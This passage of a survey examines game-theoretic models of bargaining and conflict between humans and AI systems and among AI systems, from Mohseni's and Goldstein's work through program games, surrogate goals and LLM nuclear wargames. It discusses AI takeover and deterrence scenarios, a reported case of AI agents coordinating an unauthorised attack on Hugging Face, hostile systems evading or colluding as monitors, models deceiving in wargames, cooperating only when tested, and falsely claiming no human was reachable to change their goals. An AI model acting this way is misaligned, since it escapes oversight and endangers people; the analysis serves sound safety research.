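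For example, suppose each round of trade is worth 1 to an AI system, which discounts each round by 5% relative to the one before. All future trade would then be worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose also that an attack would end trade but leave the system 12 better off than peace without trade. The system would not attack, because it would lose more in trade than it gained. But if people had less to offer and each round was worth 0.5, future trade would be worth 10, and the system would attack.

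The proposal therefore requires people to keep having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a system can produce either 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce only 1 design or 1 repair. The system gives up 10 designs for each repair it does itself, so it gains by giving a person fewer than 10 designs in exchange for a repair.

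Mohseni objects that this shows only that human work would have some value, not that it would earn people enough to live on. If the system could produce 12 more designs with the land and energy that support the person, it would do better without the person.

### When AI no longer needs people

Mohseni also points out that a peaceful bargain can be a bad one. The bargaining model compares peace with war, so it shows only that each side gets at least what it could expect from fighting. If humans once controlled all the resources and now face an equally strong AI side, they might peacefully accept half. Unless AI made those resources much more productive, humans would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

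Mohseni therefore asks when each side would be better off with the other than without it, which biologists call mutualism. Suppose an AI system with no concern for people could produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help. If people help it and receive a share x of the resources, it produces 1 − x of its full output. It gains from this exchange only if 1 − x > θ, so the most it will give people is a share of 1 − θ.

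In Mohseni's main example, if AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/s to live as well as before. If s is 5, they need a share of 0.2, and both sides can gain as long as θ is below 0.8, setting aside any larger share people might need to keep working. The system's overall capability does not affect this result, because it raises the system's output with and without human help by the same proportion.

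People would also have influence if they could damage the system. If a conflict would destroy a fraction c of the system's full output, the system would give up any share below 1 − θ + c to avoid the conflict. Once the system no longer needed people (θ = 1), they could keep the 0.2 they need only if c were greater than 0.2. Their influence would then come more from deterrence than from mutualism, since the system would prefer a world without people.

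If people had no influence of either kind, they would depend on the system caring about them. Suppose the system gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. It would give people the share of resources they need only if α times the welfare that share brings them exceeds (1 − α) times what the system could have produced with it. In Mohseni's units, if people need a fifth of the resources, α must be above 0.76 for a system that can produce 10 with all the resources and above 0.97 for one that can produce 100.

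The required weight rises because Mohseni assumes that the system always wants more resources and that its use for extra resources grows faster than people's. If people became able to do more with the same resources just as quickly, they would need an ever smaller share, and the required weight would stop rising.

The main conclusion depends on the assumption that human influence fades as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni gives reasons for this assumption but does not derive it from the model. One reason is that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But horses, unlike people, could not own the tractors or stop anyone from building them. Some economists also expect that new kinds of work for people will keep appearing.

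People could try to stop AI development while they still had influence. Mohseni shows that they might do this even when both sides would gain from continuing, because the AI could not promise them a large enough share later.

The writer Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that does not need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would be safe if AI had no use for what they own, but AI could still make them poorer without a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

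Legal rights therefore look most useful while AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but still need human help. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument because those systems might not need anything from people.

### Do AI systems form a party?

The models so far mostly treat "the AI" as one side, but millions of AI systems with different owners and tasks may have little in common. Another reader of Goldstein's summary thought neither humans nor AI systems were likely to act as one party. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only that one system, or several acting together, become powerful enough to compete with states.

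His article describes how AI workers might do this. They could begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they might vote on shared decisions, pay for their own police and collect taxes. Even without a government of their own, they could fight a guerrilla war inside an existing country.

There is already some evidence that AI systems can act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, found that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But carrying out one attack together is much easier than forming a lasting political group.

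AI systems that can fight together may still be unable to make peace. If some sign an agreement, others may ignore it, so humans will hesitate to give up anything in return. Humans have the same difficulty, because a company or government that makes a promise to an AI system cannot bind its competitors. The shifting alliances that Jackson and Morelli described could also undo a settlement among many parties.

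Even if most AI systems were friendly, hostile ones might become more common over time. Suppose friendly systems give people 10 percent of their resources, while hostile ones keep everything and use it to make copies of themselves. In Mohseni's model, hostile systems spread if their average penalty is smaller than what friendly systems give up. If monitors catch half the hostile systems and take 30 percent of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 15 percent, so hostile systems die out. If monitors catch only 20 percent of them, the average penalty is 6 percent, and hostile systems spread.

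Using AI systems as monitors adds another danger, because some of the monitors may be hostile. If a group of only friendly monitors would catch half the hostile systems, hostile systems still take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

There may also be nobody to negotiate with. One commenter on Goldstein's summary compared a disaster caused by AI to a hurricane or an asteroid. Mohseni answers a similar worry by arguing that the theory applies to a system without feelings or an inner life, as long as it behaves as if it has goals. But a bargain can work only if an offer changes what the system does. If a system would pursue its goals in the same way whatever people offered, they would have to treat it as a danger to control.

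### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work, and war games that include these systems. Most of this would be useful anyway, but it would not solve the problem of shifting power. People might even be more willing to attack if better tests showed that they would soon lose their advantage.

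He would deal with power shifts, the most serious problem in his argument, by limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. But people would have to give up the benefits of more capable AI or wait longer for them, and a limit would achieve little unless all the leading companies and countries kept to it.

He suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military AI, giving AI systems bodies, and publishing a list of what each side would lose for each kind of attack. The list might, for example, match each human city with a group of data centres. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. A clear border might help to limit a war, but the territory would be another concession that shifts power, because it would give the systems a base from which to fight.

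Goldstein also proposes making AI systems citizens of democracies or helping them form a democratic state, because democracies have rarely fought each other. The reason is uncertain, so the pattern might not extend to AI. Citizenship would also raise the problem of how to count votes when a citizen can copy itself.

Some of his other proposals would make it harder for AI systems to act together. Developers could build them in different ways so that they don't think alike, and countries could give them legal rights to encourage loyalty to existing states. These measures might prevent an organised rebellion, but they work against the idea of an AI state. They would also make it harder to find anyone who could agree to a settlement on behalf of AI systems and make them keep it.

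## AI systems that can read and bind each other

Unlike governments, AI systems may be able to read each other's code to predict what the other will do, and to bind themselves to promises they could not break. Fearon traced most wars between rational states to secrets and to promises that nobody can enforce. Two capable AI systems might therefore compare their evidence, agree on who would probably win a fight, and split the prize without fighting. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe named a strong version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

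### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, showed in 2004 that this can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player it exploits gets −1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that an unconditional promise to cooperate does not help. If one player commits to cooperating, the other does best by defecting, which earns 3 instead of 2.

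A conditional promise works better. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get 0 at best. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once, whereas the soldiers in the trenches needed repeated encounters to cooperate.

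The rule is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single blank space will defect against each other. A sturdier program would check what the other program does, not how it is written. It could run a copy of the other program, but if each program simulates the other, the simulations may never end.

A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

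Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. The result is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can establish this from the copies' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both copies find that proof and therefore cooperate.

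A program that sounds friendlier can do worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in either program produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it does so only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate too. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two copies of DupocBot cooperate, with the actions swapped.

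Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations that used eight such programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. When they used a set of ten programs instead, 97.5 percent did.

Real AI systems are much harder to read than these programs because they consist mostly of neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can yet work out by inspecting them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their simulations, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information. But they proved that, at least when players do not choose their programs at random, stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is impossible if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. Testing a system does not fully solve this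 problem, because a system that can tell a test from a real encounter could cooperate only in the test.

Even when AI systems can read each other perfectly, many outcomes remain possible. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a program game if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. In a dispute over territory, that includes an equal split and many unequal ones. Readable programs can make an agreement hold, but the players still have to settle on the same one.

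### Secrets revealed on conditions

Reading each other's code could also help AI systems with the problem of private information. In the mediation example from the Cuban missile crisis, some risk of war was unavoidable because a strong state could not prove its strength. An AI system might be able to prove its strength by revealing its code, but that could also show its rival how to defeat it.

Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war over it. B has a secret weapon that gives it a 0.8 chance of winning, so B expects 0.7 from a war. A's true expected payoff is only 0.1, but A doubts that the weapon exists. B could show A the design, but A could then build a defence that cut B's chance of winning to 0.5. Each side would then expect 0.4 from a war, and A would need to offer B only slightly more than that to avoid one. B would therefore rather keep the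 design secret and fight for an expected 0.7.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies programs that reveal a secret only if the other program will respond in an agreed way. In this example, A submits a program that will give B 0.75 if the weapon is real, and will not use the design for anything else. B's program checks A's program before revealing the design. B gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and A gets 0.25 instead of 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that under certain conditions, programs like these can avoid wasteful outcomes without a mediator.

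The conditions are demanding. A's promise must still bind it after it has seen the design, because A could then expect 0.4 from a war, more than the 0.25 it accepted. The promise must also stop A from passing the design to its owner, who may not be bound by anything. B's secret must be one that A can check, and each side must let the other inspect its program. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

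The ability to prove things can also hurt the side that has it, because silence starts to look like an admission. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with an AI adviser that wants to help a defender. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. The payoffs depend on what the attacker does:

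| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender gets 0, attacker −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender gets 2, attacker 1 | Defender gets 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender gets 3, attacker 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack. It therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose the adviser knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the adviser says so, and the attacker stays away. When the adviser says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

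Private advice can be harmful too. In another of the paper's examples, an adviser privately tells the defender a useful fact. The attacker cannot listen in but knows that the defender will be well informed, so it changes its plan, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. In both examples the defender would be better off if the adviser could commit to saying nothing. Mattsson and colleagues built these games to prove that such harm is possible, so they are not evidence of how common it would be.

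### Why capable systems might still fight

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) questions the optimistic view by sorting conflicts between AI systems by cause. Disclosure and binding promises can prevent some of these conflicts, but only if the systems can use them. Some facts may be too hard to verify, such as how a complex system would behave in a war that has never happened.

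The tools may also arrive too late. If several AI systems are gaining power quickly, a system that stops to develop ways of proving its intentions may fall behind one that doesn't. It might also expose itself to attack by making itself readable before its rivals do.

The two remaining causes would persist even if systems could prove anything and keep any promise. One is miscoordination, in which both sides commit to demands that cannot both be met. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either learns that the other has.

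A race to commit first makes this more likely. Suppose each system commits at a random moment within a ten-hour period and needs an hour to verify the other's commitment. The chance that they commit within an hour of each other is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If both hurry and commit at random moments in the first two hours, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. Each has a reason to hurry, because the first to commit can leave the other to choose between a smaller share and a fight.

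The other cause is that some systems might value conflict. Suppose each of two AI systems counts every unit the other gets as a loss of 2 to itself. If they split a good of size 1 equally, each values the result at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If they fight and end up with 0.4 each, each values the result at 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so both prefer to fight. An unequal split wouldn't satisfy both, since it would leave one side even worse off than the equal split. Spite has to be very strong to have this effect. If each system counted every unit the other gets as a loss of less than 1, some division would still be better for both than fighting.

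People would lose from such a war even if both AI systems got what they wanted. Clifton and his co-authors therefore think it may help to avoid training methods that reward spite or a taste for risk. Miscoordination seems the more serious objection to the optimistic view, because it requires only that each side wants a larger share, and nobody knows whether training is likely to produce spite as strong as in this example.

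### A demand game

Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource worth 100, and each submits either a tough program or a soft one. Two soft programs split it 50/50. If only one is tough, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both are tough, they fight and get nothing.

This is a version of Chicken. If the two sides have no signal for which of them should give way, they may end up in the equilibrium where both choose at random. If the other side is tough with probability t, being tough has an average payoff of 70(1 − t), and being soft has an average payoff of 30t + 50(1 − t), or 50 − 20t. These are equal when t = 0.4, so each side is tough 40 percent of the time. Both are tough, and therefore fight, 16 percent of the time, and each side's average payoff is 42.

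Both systems would prefer a guaranteed 50, which they could get by signing a binding agreement to split the resource equally. But each would also like to get 70, so both may submit tough programs even if the programs can read each other.

### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

DiGiovanni tried to explain how that could happen. His model, which DiGiovanni sets out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), has two AI systems called Alice and Bob, and works in four steps:

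1. Before they bargain, each can restrict which program it will later use. Alice might commit never to accept less than half, for example, or hand her decisions to a successor with particular values.
2. Each can choose whether to find out what the other has committed to. Each can also wait, think or develop better ways of making commitments.
3. Once each has committed to a single program and knows the other's, the programs bargain. They state what they demand and what they will do if the talks fail.
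4. If the demands are compatible, the two systems divide the resource. If not, each does what it said it would do, which may mean fighting.

The important choices come before the programs meet. DiGiovanni's follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, considers three ways Bob might avoid a clash and argues that none is certain to work. The demand game can illustrate all three.

Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice may expect anyone who looks to give way, so she can write her program to be tough if Bob looks, and Bob would then get 30. If he commits to being tough without looking, he gets 70 whenever Alice is soft. Committing gets him more than 30 on average if he thinks the chance that she is tough is below 4/7, or about 57 percent.

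Bob could instead submit a program that starts tough and backs down if the demands clash. Alice can write her program to be tough against any program that backs down, so Bob faces the same choice between a poor deal and a risk of conflict.

The third possibility is that Alice and Bob think so much alike that each can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. Two exact copies in identical situations would know they were going to make the same choice. They would both choose to be soft, since two soft programs get 50 each and two tough ones get nothing. But DiGiovanni thinks even systems with the same theory of how to make decisions could have different evidence or understand the situation differently.

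He concludes that we should not assume AI systems will reach an equilibrium, because they may not know each other's strategies when they commit. A side that waits until it knows the other's strategy may end up with a worse deal, so it has a reason to commit while it is still uncertain. Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is a 30 percent chance that the other is tough. Given that belief, being tough seems worth 49 and being soft 44, so each sensibly chooses to be tough, and both get nothing.

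DiGiovanni questions the usual defence of equilibrium, which is that intelligent players will learn to predict each other. He argues that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new dispute with much higher stakes, and he doubts that all rational systems will reason the same way. He also notes that people often fail to behave as equilibrium models predict. He proposes that researchers work out what AI systems would plausibly believe about each other and what those beliefs would lead them to do.

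His argument shows that a clash is possible, but without assuming equilibrium, the model predicts very little. If Alice and Bob had each put the chance at 50 percent instead of 30, both would have been soft and split the resource equally. DiGiovanni admits that it is hard to say what AI systems would believe.

The model also leaves out some things that could keep the peace. Alice and Bob deal only with each other, so neither risks gaining a reputation for aggression. The model also omits their developers' choices, although two companies could agree in advance to build systems that split disputed resources equally. On the other hand, DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has private information, which makes peace easier. He does not expect these two simplifications to change which remedies look most promising.

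### Making conflict less harmful

Making a possible clash between AI systems less destructive can backfire in the demand game. Suppose each system gets 20 from a conflict instead of nothing. Being tough is then less risky, so both systems are tough more often. In the new equilibrium, 70(1 − t) + 20t = 50 − 20t, so each is tough with probability t = 2/3. The milder conflict happens 44 percent of the time, and each system expects only 36.7.

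| What each side gets from conflict | How often each side is tough | How often they fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 20, and behaviour adjusts | 67% | 44% | 36.7 |
| 20, and behaviour stays the same | 40% | 16% | 45.2 |

If both sides bargained as though conflict were still worth nothing (last row), they would fight as rarely as before and lose less when they did, so each would expect 42 + 0.16 × 20 = 45.2.

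A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2021. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. "Safe" means the agents do not have to predict how their bargaining would have gone or agree on what a fair deal is.

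AI systems could do this with the kind of simulated war that Clifton proposed for countries. Two systems make the demands they would have made anyway, and run the simulation only if they cannot agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a possible precedent in single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. The loser must still accept the result, but AI systems that can bind themselves might be able to guarantee that they will.

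Two systems could also agree to rule out the worst kinds of conflict. In one of the Center's examples, A demands half of the influence over a new AI system's values. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep their demands but agree that, if the talks fail, both will try to seize control and B won't use the device. That would still be terrible for everyone else, but better than B setting off the device.

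### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something new that a system learns to care about so that an opponent will threaten it instead of what the system's owner values. Suppose a rival threatens to wreck a company's factory, worth 100, unless the company's AI system pays 20. The system pays 90 percent of the time, and the rival carries out the threat the other 10 percent. The company loses 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 on average.

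Now suppose the company gives its system a strong aversion to the deletion of a worthless file, so that the system is as likely to pay when the rival threatens the file as when it threatens the factory. If deleting the file would be slightly cheaper for the rival than wrecking the factory, the rival would rather threaten the file. The rival receives the same payments as before, but when the system refuses to pay, the company loses only the file. The company's average loss falls from 28 to 18.

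The system must be exactly as willing to pay as before. If the rival suspects that the system does not really care about the file, it will go back to threatening the factory. A system that gives in too easily will attract more threats. Surrogate goals also do nothing to stop extortion, since the rival still collects its 20 most of the time.

### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The main difficulty is getting both sides to keep bargaining as they did before. In the demand game with the milder conflict, suppose Alice is still tough 40 percent of the time. If Bob does the same, he expects 45.2, but if he is always tough, he expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. Alice has the same incentive, and if both are always tough, each gets only 20.

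Alice could refuse to soften the conflict unless Bob's program makes the same demands it would have made if she had refused. To check this, she has to read his program and work out how it would have behaved in a situation that did not occur. That may be possible with a short program, but it would be much harder with a neural network.

Even a perfect check of Bob's program would not reveal why he chose it. Suppose he demands 60 percent whether or not Alice agrees to soften the conflict. He passes her test, but he may have chosen 60 because he expected her to agree, and would have chosen 50 if he had known she would refuse. Researchers at the Center have not settled whether Bob only needs to pass Alice's test, or whether his demands must also not depend on what he expects her to do.

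This is one reason the order of decisions may matter. If a company adopts a surrogate goal before its system decides how to respond to threats, the system makes that decision while it still has something to lose. If the company chooses the response first, knowing that later threats will target a worthless file, it can be more reckless.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise a more hopeful result from 2024. If agents are sufficiently transparent to each other, then under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each has a reason to use a program that renegotiates after a clash. If they all do, each gets at least as much as it would from the agreement it likes least.

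In the demand game, the agreement each side likes least is worth 30 to that side. That is much better than a conflict worth nothing, but less than the 42 each side expected at the start. If both sides get 30 after a clash, a tough program never does worse than a soft one, so both sides may be tough every time and get 30. The result is therefore most valuable when an ordinary conflict would be catastrophic and a guaranteed minimum matters more than the average.

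The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to use. For example, each might propose a simulated war that favours its own weapons, creating a new bargaining problem. Macé and colleagues' approach partly solves this by letting each side offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one.

Oesterheld has raised the more basic doubt that a safe Pareto improvement may not be the best choice available, even if it is better for everyone than the way they would otherwise have bargained. An agent that can change how it bargains could do something else, as Bob can by always being tough.

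Rules that developers make for other reasons could block these methods. A company might sensibly forbid its AI system to change its own goals without human approval. The Center points out that if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. This exception would be risky, because a system seeking to change its goals for other reasons would have an incentive to claim falsely that nobody was available.

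### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of the programs that researchers studied in program games, but language models can now write them too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well these models understand other players' programs. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

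The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names for the strategies, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless text. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

This is promising, but the task was much easier than predicting what a program will do when it is reading yours. Mistakes would also matter more when both sides depend on reading each other correctly. Suppose two programs each cooperate only after recognising the other as cooperative, and each independently fails to recognise this one time in six. Both would then cooperate only about 69 percent of the time.

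In the next experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage.

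The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points if its opponent takes one. All three kinds of agent generally earned the most against the cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents to some extent, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

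Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the results to simulate populations in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their earnings always took over. Being able to read each other's programs therefore did not reliably favour cooperative agents.

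It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they grew simpler and more like Tit for Tat, which depends only on the opponent's last move. The agents still studied their opponents between stages, since a language model judge classified only about 10 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But agents that meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate without reading code, so a game played only once would be a better test of Tennenholtz's idea.

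*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This avoids formal proofs but loses DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a model can misread a program or be misled by one written to deceive it.

Language models can also help with formal proofs. Anthropic's models wrote most of the computer-checked proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, who did not have to trust the models because separate software verified every step. The work took two months and came to about 159,000 lines, though the programs it analysed were only a few lines long.

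Researchers know less about how language models would handle the commitments themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. In its researchers' experience, models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

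## Language models in simulated crises and repeated games

Unlike most of the AI systems discussed so far, language models already exist, so researchers can put them in charge of imaginary countries and record what they choose. The theory of conflict suggests that, if the models reason strategically, they should discount threats that an opponent loses nothing by making, and show restraint when they expect to face the same opponent many more times. Their choices also should not change when a scenario is reworded but the stakes and odds stay the same.

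Much of this work began with two studies from 2024, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues describe in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

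### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play a much longer game against each other. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a far larger army and a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable.

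In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

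Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6, and Gemini won 4. The results depended heavily on whether the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

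| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, some as small as a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Otherwise, models de-escalated only by fighting less intensely.

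### Nuclear threats, nuclear use and accidents

Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as moving nuclear weapons forward or announcing that their use was under consideration, in 95 percent of games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons, in 95 percent of games.

The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be below 95 percent. Payne counted every action with a value of 450 or more as nuclear use, but two of the higher options are only threats. At 850 a state targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a final warning. A state that went straight from conventional war to 850 would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. Payne reports three threats of this kind before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Some games did include strikes, and GPT-5.2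 won one against Claude with a limited nuclear strike on the last turn.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it expected an imminent enemy strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. It had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes in one game and issued a final warning in the other.

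The final warning was especially dangerous because the only step above it was all-out war, so any accident at that level led to catastrophe. Each final warning carried at least a 5 percent chance of such an accident. Issuing one resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was trying to stop short of all-out war. If so, it was not practising brinkmanship on purpose.

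The simulation prompted models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation had been accidental, but none did. Staying silent may have been sensible, because a deliberate attacker would also claim that its attack was an accident. But opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them.

### Threats that cost nothing

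Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. After the other 73 percent, it either escalated or carried on as before. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but these figures do not establish that, because the 73 percent includes opponents who carried on as before.

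To judge whether threats worked, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. If they did so 20 percent of the time, threats helped slightly, but if they did so 35 percent of the time, threats made things worse. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the overall rate of de-escalation after threats mostly reflects how opponents responded to one unreliable model.

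Fearon's theory of costly signals gives little reason to expect these threats to have much effect. Making them required no sacrifice, and the only penalty for bluffing was a worse reputation.

Payne also argues that the models practised deception. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had signalled about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's actions reliably matched its signals at the lower levels of conflict, including moving nuclear weapons forward. But when it chose a nuclear test, a nuclear threat against enemy forces or a limited nuclear strike, it acted more aggressively than it had signalled 70 percent of the time. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

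The timing of the signals makes this reading doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, a model saw its opponent's signal only after both had acted, so a false signal could not mislead the opponent about that turn, though it could affect the sender's reputation later. In one game that Payne presents as a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on its last turn. Gemini, which could not yet see the signal, predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it signalled.

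### What the game rewarded

The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright by gaining 5 points of territory, and if time ran out, the side with more territory won. The two sides had no way to end the crisis by agreeing to divide the territory. War weakened their armies, which mattered in later turns, but the deaths of millions of people did not lower either side's score.

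Under these rules, whatever one side gained the other lost, so there was no bargaining range and the puzzle that Fearon's theory starts from did not arise. Conceding also always did worse on that turn than returning to the starting positions, so it could help only if it persuaded the opponent to relax. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence that they would reject a good settlement if one were available.

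The rules did not force every game to escalate, though. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Each result comes from a single game.

The scenarios themselves pushed the models towards force. In one, the models were told that allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, they were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. A third mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. For a model that accepted the second scenario's claims, the theory of first-strike advantage predicts an attack. Claude instead noted that the intelligence was unreliable, opened that game by pulling its forces back,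 and eventually won.

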